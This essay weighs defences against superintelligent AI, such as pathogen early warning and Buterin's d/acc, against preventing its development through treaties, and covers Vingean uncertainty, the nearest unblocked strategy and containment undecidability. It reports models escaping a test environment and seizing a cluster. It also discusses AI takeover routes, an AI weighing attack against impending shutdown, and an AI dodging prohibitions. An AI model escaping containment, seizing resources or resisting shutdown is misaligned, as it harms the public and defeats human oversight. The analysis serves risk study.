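# Reducing catastrophic risk from superintelligent AI by blocking attack routes or by preventing its development

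## Two ways to reduce the risk

People can reduce the risk of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI in two broad ways. They can work out the ways such a system could do harm and block them, or they can try to stop anyone from building it. Many people support some of each, but money, talent and political attention are limited, and the two approaches rest on different beliefs about what humans can foresee and what governments can enforce.

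Both kinds of work were under way on a modest scale in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit linked to the AI developer OpenAI, gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, an organisation that works on defences against pandemics. According to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, the money will help its staff read the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without a list of known germs to search for, and cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three. Governments would want technology to verify how rivals use their AI chips before they trusted them to keep an agreement to slow or halt development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated that barely 50 people worldwide work on such verification, even by optimistic measures. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm's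 engineers are building a pilot on a single rack of NVIDIA chips, meant to repeat a sample of the chips' work and check whether the results match.

IFP estimates that a test cluster for verification might cost tens of millions of dollars, roughly as much as a single grant for one early-warning project. The whole verification field is short of such equipment. IFP wants more work on both verification and early warning, and it urges the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, to put $80 million a year into pathogen early warning. It wants verification mainly for limits narrower than a full halt. It argues that without the technology, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would probably have to rely on mass inspections or shut data centres down.

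### The terms of the debate

Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle the technology, defines it in nearly the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a slightly stricter definition that covers all cognitive tasks.

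A misaligned system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not accept. This can happen because a modern AI system's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights, which are set by automated training rather than by developers. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust those weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal. Takeover means that an AI system gains control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not it kills anyone.

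An attack route is a means by which a hostile AI could do catastrophic harm, such as a pandemic or a cyberattack. A pathway defence blocks or weakens only one route. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers and orders. General hardening makes society less vulnerable to many routes at once, including routes that nobody has thought of. Similarly, a household that stores water, tinned food and a torch is better prepared for a flood, a blackout or a strike.

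Prevention means stopping or delaying the development of superintelligence. As long as no one builds it, no one needs to defend against attacks by it. The means could be a law, a treaty, an agreement among developers, or deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, expect states to threaten sabotage against any rival that rushes to dominate AI.

The line between a pathway defence and general hardening is blurry. SecureBio's system should catch germs that appear in no catalogue, so it is quite general within biology, but it does not protect a power grid. Similarly, one of IFP's proposals is to have AI translate widely used open-source code into a safer programming language. That would remove whole classes of software flaws, known and unknown, but would not protect against pandemics.

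No publicly known AI system was superintelligent in December 2026, but AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they carried out a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. In SecureBio's evaluations, leading models outscored every human expert it had tested, each in that expert's own field. According to IFP, in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IFP also says that AI's hacking capabilities were doubling roughly every five months, a rate that would increase them more than fivefold if it held for a year.

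### Three outcomes

"Catastrophe" in this debate can mean human extinction. It can also mean a loss of control, where people survive, perhaps even in comfort, but permanently lose the power to decide their own future. A third meaning is a disaster that kills a great many people but leaves the rest able to recover and still in control. Scher and colleagues mainly distinguish between harms that humanity can probably survive, in which they include AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons in human hands, and permanent disempowerment by the AI systems themselves. They think disempowerment would plausibly end in extinction, because the AI might kill people to stop them from building a competitor or might pursue goals that do not include human survival.

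A defence can succeed against one of these outcomes and fail against another. Suppose that stockpiled respirators and early warning would save one person in ten from the worst imaginable pandemic, whether a terrorist group or a hostile AI released the germ. That would prevent extinction in both cases. After a terrorist attack, the survivors could in time rebuild, so the disaster would count as recoverable. But if a hostile AI was responsible and still running, the survivors would have to oppose it with a tenth of their former numbers, and they would very likely have lost control for good.

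People can also lose control of AI without an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual version, in which companies that keep humans in charge of decisions lose out to companies that hand those decisions to AI, and armies face the same pressure. Each step looks sensible at the time. Eventually nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy, and people have lost the skills to run things themselves. An early-warning system for pathogens would not detect this process. Rules that keep people in command of weapons and power grids might help a good deal, though they would not stop a virus.

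If prevention worked, it would stop superintelligence from causing any of the three outcomes. But the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would keep current AI applications available, and current models already contain a lot of biological knowledge. They reasonably argue that halting progress towards superintelligence would also limit misuse, since nobody would get access to much more powerful models. Even so, if AI development stopped tomorrow, there would still be reason to keep sequencing wastewater to detect pathogens.

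### How fast, and at what cost to each side

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that AI will take over AI research. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, developers build one system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, then run 10,000 copies of it, which nominally equals the labour of a million researchers. The real gain would be far smaller because experiments take time and chips are limited, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. SecureBio aims to reach three-day detection in about a year. With a tenfold speed-up, AI would by then be as advanced as people had expected it to be in a decade.

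It is unclear how likely this is. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, another large AI developer, expect full automation of AI research by 2028. In a simple model from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, AI does over 99% of the tasks by 2032. But if data runs short, or if skill at problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to messier work, automation might only keep the present trend going. Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its recent Mythos models began a steeper trend, but the independent group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

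A fast takeoff is usually presented as a problem for defenders, who need years to build factories and replace old software, but it also makes prevention harder because diplomacy is slow. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement takes, the greater the chance that AI chips will have spread too widely, or that AI-run research will have moved too fast, for anyone to monitor.

The other recurring quantity is the offence–defence balance, which compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of defending against it. If a $20 crowbar opens a $2,000 door, the burglar has the advantage. Attackers seem to have a large advantage in biology. According to IFP, this is because attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack manufacturing capacity and physical infrastructure, which AI supplies much less readily.

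It is harder to judge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Hendrycks and colleagues think that attackers have the advantage against power grids and water systems, where operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years, but concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. IFP hopes that a three-year national programme to find and repair flaws with AI could help shift the advantage to defenders. Most of these judgements concern human attackers assisted by AI. The main disagreement is about much cleverer opponents, against whom an advantage that defenders have over roughly equally clever attackers may not hold.

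### Where the disagreement lies

Some people, including Scher and colleagues, think only prevention is acceptable. The best-known argument for this view compares humanity to a chess novice who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can be sure of losing. Supporters of hardening, such as the programmer Vitalik Buterin with his "d/acc" programme, want to speed up defensive technology so that most kinds of attack fail. Some researchers look for safeguards based on physical limits or mathematical proof, because they think no amount of intelligence can get around either. Others would both harden the world and restrain development, because neither looks dependable alone.

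The best evidence that such camps differ in more than their values comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). The paper extracted 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI from episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series whose guests include many scientists and technologists. Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Two language models separately broke each argument into premises and labelled each premise as a fact, forecast, definition, causal claim or value judgement, and a third model merged their work. The same set of models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones in 9,182 pairs and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. In the contradictory pairs, the models looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even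 if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements on existential risk | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about how things work or what will happen, and about a ninth were about values. The sample is unusual because one podcast host chose everyone in it, and language models did nearly all the sorting. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and fully accepted 196, but extracting an argument is easier than deciding which disagreement is at the root of a dispute. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, which put opposing experts through months of structured discussion, reached the same conclusion, which gives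 the finding some support.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that respondents tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Those who had never heard of basic terms from the safety literature worried less, but this correlation doesn't show whether unfamiliarity with the literature reduces worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to read it.

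Koçak and colleagues compare the views of two experts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control of superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a large population of well-behaved AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures catching up with new threats applies to a threat that allows no second try.

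The match with the four positions is imperfect, because many optimists on the podcast doubted that superintelligence was coming soon, and none of the four positions depends on that doubt. But LeCun and Yampolskiy's differences are closely related to the questions that decide between blocking attack routes and preventing development. These questions are what contests against much stronger players show about the weaker side's chances, whether a list of attack routes can ever be complete enough to rely on, whether defenders can keep pace once attackers have better AI, and whether governments and companies can prevent development without giving up more than they would accept. Someone who expects defences to fail may still fund them if they are even more sure that nobody will stop building superintelligent AI.

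## The argument that only prevention works against an unpredictable opponent

The best-known case for relying on prevention alone is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so nobody should build one. Its online material includes *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a short answer that compares a superintelligence with Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human.

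Anyone who could predict every move the chess engine Stockfish makes could play as well as Stockfish by making those moves. No human plays that well, so no human can predict all its moves, yet anyone can predict that it will win against a human. Strategic unpredictability means that a weaker player can't foresee a stronger player's moves, even when the result is easy to foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, people will be less able to predict what the systems will do but more certain that they will achieve their goals. If a superintelligence has a goal that leaves no room for people, people will lose in a way that nobody can describe beforehand.

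A novice playing Stockfish can't predict how they will be checkmated, but that tells them little about their chances of winning. Similarly, sceptics who ask exactly how an AI would defeat humanity learn little about the risk from a vague answer, though they often find it reassuring. People who block the attacks they can think of are safe only from those attacks, and a much cleverer opponent would probably choose a different one. An online explainer, *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, makes this argument explicitly and concludes that people would struggle to stop a misaligned superintelligence from outmanoeuvring them. The web page for the book's sixth chapter, *We'd Lose*, makes a weaker claim than the chapter's title, calling attempts to counter, contain or keep up with such systems "a dicey affair".

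A failed search for attacks is stronger evidence of safety when the searchers are better at finding them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence would have a fatal route open to it, and asks a team of experts to look for one. If the team would find an existing route nine times out of ten, then finding nothing cuts the probability to about 9%. If the team would find it only one time in five, the probability falls only to about 44%. If humans are as bad at finding a superintelligence's best moves as novices are at finding Stockfish's, a failed search is very weak evidence of safety.

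### Predicting the winner without the moves

The word "Vingean" refers to Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the former online encyclopedia Arbital, quotes Vinge's recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected the story because neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a thing. Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI for Arbital, had turned the writer's problem into an argument about chess in two essays from October 2008.

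In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky, by his own account a very weak player, imagines playing former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He can guess that Kasparov is more likely to play a standard opening move than a strange one, and that he won't leave himself open to checkmate on the next turn. He is less sure that Kasparov won't give up his queen, because Kasparov might have a reason that a weak player can't see. So for any position, Yudkowsky could assign a probability to each legal move.

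Suppose that a computer picks its moves at random, using exactly those probabilities. Yudkowsky would be as uncertain about each of its moves as he would be about Kasparov's, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, he has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed.

The example shows that unpredictability alone doesn't make an opponent dangerous, since the random player is as hard to predict as Kasparov but poses no threat. Kasparov wins because he chooses moves for where they lead, and his moves are hard to foresee only because he sees further ahead than his opponent. The case for prevention therefore rests on how capable a superintelligence would be at achieving its goals in the world. People couldn't make up for that capability by preparing for particular moves,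 because they couldn't predict them.

The next day's essay, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster, when a weak player would guess the same moves for both. Yudkowsky answers that the belief is a prediction about how the game ends. The better someone thinks Kasparov is, the more probability they assign to final positions in which he has won. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because they believe that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

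One reader objected in the comments that there is nothing remarkable about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Anything that steers towards a goal behaves this way. The reader added that we expect Kasparov to win because of his record. This is a bigger problem for the argument than the reader may have intended, because a superintelligence has no record, unlike Kasparov or Stockfish. Confidence that it would win has to come from a theory of what intelligence can do outside games, or from contests that resemble this one closely enough.

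### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy has tried to turn the chess argument into a theorem. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) he defines unpredictability as our inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
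2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition was false.

Yampolskiy repeats this very short proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). It rules out only exact and reliable prediction of a superintelligence's decisions in general. He says that people might still do better than chance, which may be all that defenders need. For example, a guard who knows that a prisoner will try the back gate sometime this week doesn't have to predict the prisoner's other decisions.

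The inference from the second step to the third is also doubtful. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, couldn't have predicted its moves in their heads. But they could have got a good idea of its next move by running a second copy on the same hardware, without needing to play chess at a grandmaster's level. The developers of a superintelligence could also run a copy and watch what it does, though a copy under test might not behave as the original would in the world.

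A bigger limitation is that the proof doesn't depend on how much smarter the opponent is. It would apply equally to a colleague who is slightly cleverer than you. You couldn't predict all of that colleague's decisions, but you would win a fair share of your arguments and chess games. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence, but he doesn't say how large a gap makes defeat near certain. Yudkowsky has been less sure of defeat than his book's title suggests. After the Go program AlphaGo unexpectedly lost a game to Lee Sedol, he conceded in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that machines may stay superhuman but beatable over a wider range of ability than he had thought.

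Yampolskiy concludes from his theorem that AI can never be 100% safe, but he thinks people can still make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design. He also quotes people who think a good deal is predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that competing superintelligences would follow economic logic in some respects, and that their builders' values would shape what they do. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some futures. If Nielsen is right, defenders could rule out whole classes of attack without predicting an AI's specific moves.

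### Closing one route at a time

Suppose the novice playing Stockfish could veto one of its moves each turn. Stockfish would usually have another move nearly as good, and the novice would probably still lose. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a similar problem for programmers who try to correct an AI by forbidding one bad behaviour after another. The nearest unblocked strategy is the option most like the forbidden one among those the prohibition fails to cover.

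In Arbital's example, programmers successfully give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which it does this, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it considers inventing one that isn't listed. They then forbid it to drug people by force with any substance. It considers building a separate machine to do so, then paying humans to do it, and then advertising heroin so that people take it by choice. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, it is too capable for the programmers to edit against its will.

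According to Arbital, this pattern is likely when three things are true. The AI chooses actions for their results, so whatever made the forbidden option attractive also makes similar options attractive. There are too many similar options for anyone to check them all. And the programmers haven't managed to tell the AI exactly what they value. A chess program doesn't need repeated patches, because its makers can define a win completely. Similarly, when a government bans a profitable practice, businesses often move to the closest legal alternative.

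One commenter on the page thought that sensible developers would never build a system this way, since a design that maximises a crude goal and relies on patches looks certain to fail. Someone replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something, whatever their designers intended. Neither could settle the question, and today's systems only partly fit the scenario, since they get their behaviour from training and not from a written table of penalties.

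Arbital's happiness story is about restrictions on an AI's goals, whereas a pathway defence leaves the goals unchanged and puts an obstacle in the world, such as a check on orders for synthetic DNA. The story's idea applies to such a defence only if the AI still wants what it wanted before it met the obstacle, which is easy to grant if the AI is hostile. The AI must also have another route that works nearly as well. This is plausible in the story, where one drug is about as easy to supply as another, but in the real world the next-best route might take years longer, depend on far more human help or be much easier to notice. The AI must also find that route and finish using it before people respond, and in the story the programmers catch every plan except the last.

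An AI can also obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, as with the drug that isn't on the list, whereas an obstacle such as a locked door has no wording to exploit. To get past the lock, an attacker has to find a flaw that the locksmith missed, and there may not be one.

So the idea of a nearest unblocked strategy gives good reason to think that blocking one route will help less than it appears to, because the attacker can switch to another. How much less depends on how good the remaining routes are. Closing one of ten equally good routes achieves almost nothing, but closing the only good one achieves a great deal, just as the novice's veto would matter a lot in a chess position where only one move wins. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds only if the real world is more like the case with ten good routes, and the idea doesn't show that it is.

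### What the computability result proves

Arbital suggests listing what an AI is allowed to do and ruling out everything else. Nobody could impose such a list on a hostile system that was already loose, but developers might keep a new system confined and release it only after checking that it was safe. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can make this check correctly for every possible program.

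Alfonseca and colleagues base their proof on a result of Alan Turing's. Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can correctly determine which will happen for every program and input. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues then suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists, one that can determine in finite time whether running any given program on any given input will harm humans.

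Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, which does two things in order. It runs T on I in isolation, where T can't hurt anyone. If T ever finishes, HaltHarm then carries out an action that harms humans. It follows that

HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T stops on input I.

Giving HaltHarm to the perfect harm-checker would therefore show whether T stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every T and every I, so the perfect harm-checker can't exist. A perfect containment system can't exist either, because it would have to block every harmful program and let every harmless one run.

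The theorem is sound, but it is about all programs at once and leaves open whether a particular program can be shown to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that a closely related theorem makes it undecidable whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one password. People still write password checkers that do this, and can prove that they work, because they choose a program simple enough to understand.

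They illustrate how hard such questions get with the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 nobody knew the answer even for programs with five internal states. The record-holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 candidates had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that this record can't be beaten. So a specific case can be solved even though the general problem is undecidable.

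Alfonseca and colleagues answer this by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program its input describes, so no procedure could get every possible input right even for that one system. But the same is true of an ordinary laptop. They acknowledge that billions of programs run on connected machines with no formal guarantee of safety, and that people use their phones every day without incident. They doubt that people could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence. They also think formal proofs, which engineers have used for tasks such as train scheduling, would be too restrictive for a system that takes in the whole state of the world. They may well be right, but these are judgements about difficulty that they did not prove.

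The theorem also permits a cautious checker that rejects every program it can't prove harmless. It would never let a harmful program through, as long as its model of the world was correct, but it would also reject many harmless ones, perhaps including all the useful ones. The other option, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss, is to accept approximate answers with a small but positive error rate, which is alarming if a single error could be fatal. But prevention can fail too, since a government or company might break an agreement undetected, so the remaining risk in containment doesn't settle which approach is safer.

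### Is the world enough like chess?

A person who knows the basic strategy of noughts and crosses can always draw against a superintelligence, because they already know a good reply to every move. Yudkowsky (2015) uses the game in *Cognitive uncontainability* as an example of a domain so small that people can hold all of an opponent's options in their heads. So the prediction that the smarter side will win applies only where there are too many possibilities for the weaker side to work through.

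*Rich domain*, a short companion entry, defines such places more exactly. A domain is rich, relative to some level of intelligence, to the extent that its possibilities are too many and too irregular for that intelligence to find all the best strategies, and its known rules don't make it easy to prove that a given outcome can't be reached. The entry's examples run in rough order from noughts and crosses through chess and Go to the human brain, the internet and the real world.

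People who hold the prevention view reply that small domains hardly exist outside theory. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* observes that someone playing chess across a real table can win by doing things that aren't chess moves, such as annoying or bribing the opponent, or rearranging the pieces when the opponent isn't looking. Yudkowsky makes the same point about noughts and crosses, where an AI that found a way to send radio signals from its own circuits could hire a bystander to punch the human player.

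He also describes a stronger form of the problem, where people wouldn't recognise a winning move even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces. But they wouldn't understand why an air conditioner should work, even if they saw a drawing of one, because they wouldn't know the physics. Similarly, if a superintelligence knew facts about the world that humans don't, we wouldn't understand why some of its plans should work.

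This is a convincing reason to doubt that anyone could list everything a superintelligence might do. It is less convincing on the second half of the definition, proving that something is out of reach, because that can sometimes be done without a list. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example that chemistry is understood well enough to be confident that no mind, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Arbital also acknowledges that some connections between things are useless to everyone. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but an AI presumably couldn't use that pull.

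Arbital proposes that people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that they can't foresee what a superintelligence could do, unless its options are about as narrow as those of a machine that only reports whether mathematical statements have proofs. That chance is high enough to worry about when the stakes are extinction, but people are far more confident than that when they predict that Stockfish will beat a novice.

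Even in a rich domain, skill is not enough without resources. A chess player with only a king left can't checkmate, and strong players can lose to weaker ones if they start with far fewer pieces. An AI would start with no body or territory, and it would depend on computers that people own and could switch off.

The usual answer is that intelligence is a way of getting resources. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) argues that finding better solutions to problems matters a great deal in conflicts between people, violent or not. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that a system as far above us as we are above ants could develop technologies we would struggle to imagine, and that these would probably give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. In July 2026, OpenAI models seized a computing cluster, which showed that AI systems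 can already take resources nobody meant to give them. But controlling a country would take far more than a computing cluster, and the more an AI still has to acquire, the more chances people have to notice and stop it.

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs wouldn't need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. If they were only about as capable as people but came to outnumber them and control more resources, they could win by acting together. Limits on how many AIs run and what they control would therefore address this risk directly, whether or not anyone could foresee the AIs' moves.

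The chess comparison also takes the opponent's aim for granted, because Stockfish is known to be playing to win. The visitor in Yudkowsky's example expects to reach the airport only because they know that the friend wants to take them there. A superintelligence's ability to reliably achieve its goals is bad only if those goals are wrong, and its unpredictability doesn't show that they would be. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists this among three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

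Supporters of prevention reply that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can set its billions of weights by hand. They add that an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. Energy, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would tend to seek them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Arbital argues that people may be more confident about these intermediate aims than about an AI's final goals. For example, someone who found a huge alien machine efficiently gathering energy could tell that it had a purpose without knowing what it was.

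But this second reply also helps defenders, because if people can predict what a hostile AI would need, they can watch and guard those things. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* takes this view, describing the ways an AI might seize power as "somewhat definable and consistent". They often involve exploiting flaws in systems, manipulating people and quickly gaining resources or control of infrastructure. Yudkowsky's example of the drive through the strange city can be read the same way. Someone who wanted to stop the car could wait at the airport without predicting any of its turns, but they would need to be sure that it was the only airport and that they could hold it.

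## The argument for making the world harder to attack

Defenders who can't predict an attacker's moves can still make targets harder to damage. A town can build in brick without knowing where the next fire will start. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has built a programme around this idea. He thinks this approach could help even against a superintelligence, as long as no AI gets far ahead of all the others.

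Buterin set out the programme in November 2023, in a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism". According to Fortune (2023), he was responding to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees that technology has done far more good than harm, and he thinks delaying it by even a decade does great harm. But he treats AI as a special case, because it is a new type of mind that might overtake ours. He also doesn't think the pursuit of profit will select the technologies that protect people.

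### Speeding up defence

Buterin calls the programme d/acc, where "acc" is short for "acceleration" and the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means that protective technologies should advance faster than dangerous ones. A follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), explains why he wants all the parts together by describing what would happen without each one. If people speed up technology and spread it widely but don't favour defence, attacks stay easy, and the result is either a catastrophe or a protector who takes power permanently. If a central authority runs the defences, people have no protection against that authority. If people try to hold technology back, they lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats gains an advantage.

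Buterin illustrates his goal with an imagined pandemic in 2042. The day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, people can already update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary medical equipment will follow within weeks, and filters and ventilation already keep transmission low. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak in two months. Twenty years earlier, the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid. None of these measures requires knowing whether someone released the virus, or who did.

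In the same essay, Buterin describes three ways an AI could take over the world. It could hack our computers, create a plague, or persuade us to trust it or to distrust each other. He pairs each with a kind of defence.

Buterin found the most compelling criticism to be that there might not be time to build these defences. He accepts that if superintelligence is only about five years away, people may also have to slow AI down. He would start with legal liability, which he suggests extending to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week, and the bodies could permit only all the chips or none, so no government could exempt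 its army. He calls both measures stopgaps, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what needs a supercomputer today. The best-known advocate of hardening therefore also wants the option of a pause, mainly to allow time to build the defences.

### Granting the scenario until the final attack

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027. In the worse of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 wins people's trust and then, in 2030, kills almost everyone, mainly with biological weapons. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) focuses on this attack. Buterin expects superhuman AI to take longer, but for the sake of argument he accepts the scenario's events up to that point.

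Buterin's main complaint is that the scenario makes the leading AI enormously more powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. This fits badly with the scenario's own forecast that medicine will have cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings. In all his arguments, he assumes that technology which strengthens the attacker also reaches the defenders.

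A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. If defences push it below one, the outbreak shrinks. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 because infected people would know to stay at home, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If the measures work independently, the combined factor is 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Common estimates for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, are 12 to 18, so this would just about stop it. But Buterin's range for the total is 10 to 20, and a tenfold cut would leave measles spreading slowly. The figures also depend on nearly everyone adopting the measures, and they describe diseases that already exist.

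Buterin thinks a biological war with a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, and he acknowledges that these defences wouldn't cover some of the scenario's other weapons, such as tiny armed drones. But he argues that a high chance of an attack failing, even partly, would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

How well this deterrent would work depends on what the AI has to lose. Suppose it values complete control at 100 and defeat at 0. If it values its present position at 80, it gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 80%. If it expects people to shut it down soon, it might value its present position at only 10, and then it gains by attacking at any chance above 10%. So the deterrent works best on an AI that people have already given a lot of power, and by then they may be losing control even without an attack.

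Buterin admits he is more optimistic than most experts about defending against hacking. He agrees that an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws at first. But once developers have similar tools, they can search their own code before releasing it. Some bugs would remain, because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a program and because companies often prefer new features to better security. He thinks neither problem applies to the systems that keep people alive.

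His evidence includes a chart of falling bug rates based on a survey by an AI research tool, which is weak support for a claim about superintelligent attackers. His better argument uses the scenario's own numbers. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed, and if they couldn't write secure code for critical systems, they would be much less powerful than described. This argument doesn't address whether they would want to write such code.

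To protect people from AI persuasion, Buterin wants them to get information from many separate places and to have AI on their own devices that works only for them. This AI would help each person analyse what a superintelligent persuader tells them, and would be only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. He points to a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone to check links and rumours, though that is much easier than resisting a superintelligence. He doubts that everyone would adopt such tools in time, but thinks it may be enough if politicians, officials and some company staff do.

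Buterin names three conditions that must all hold for defences to save more than a few hobbyists. The leading AI must not control all the local authorities that run physical security, it must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, all three would hold only about a third of the time. They probably aren't independent, because an AI too weak to hack every defence may also be too weak to control public information. The real chance could therefore be closer to 70%.

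### Protecting the targets or watching everyone

Buterin still wants to slow superintelligence down, and would prefer that it arrive in ten years rather than three, or better still in thirty. But he wants more of the defensive effort to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". He is arguing against a conclusion that people often draw from Nick Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis.

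The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes the three features of this condition. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

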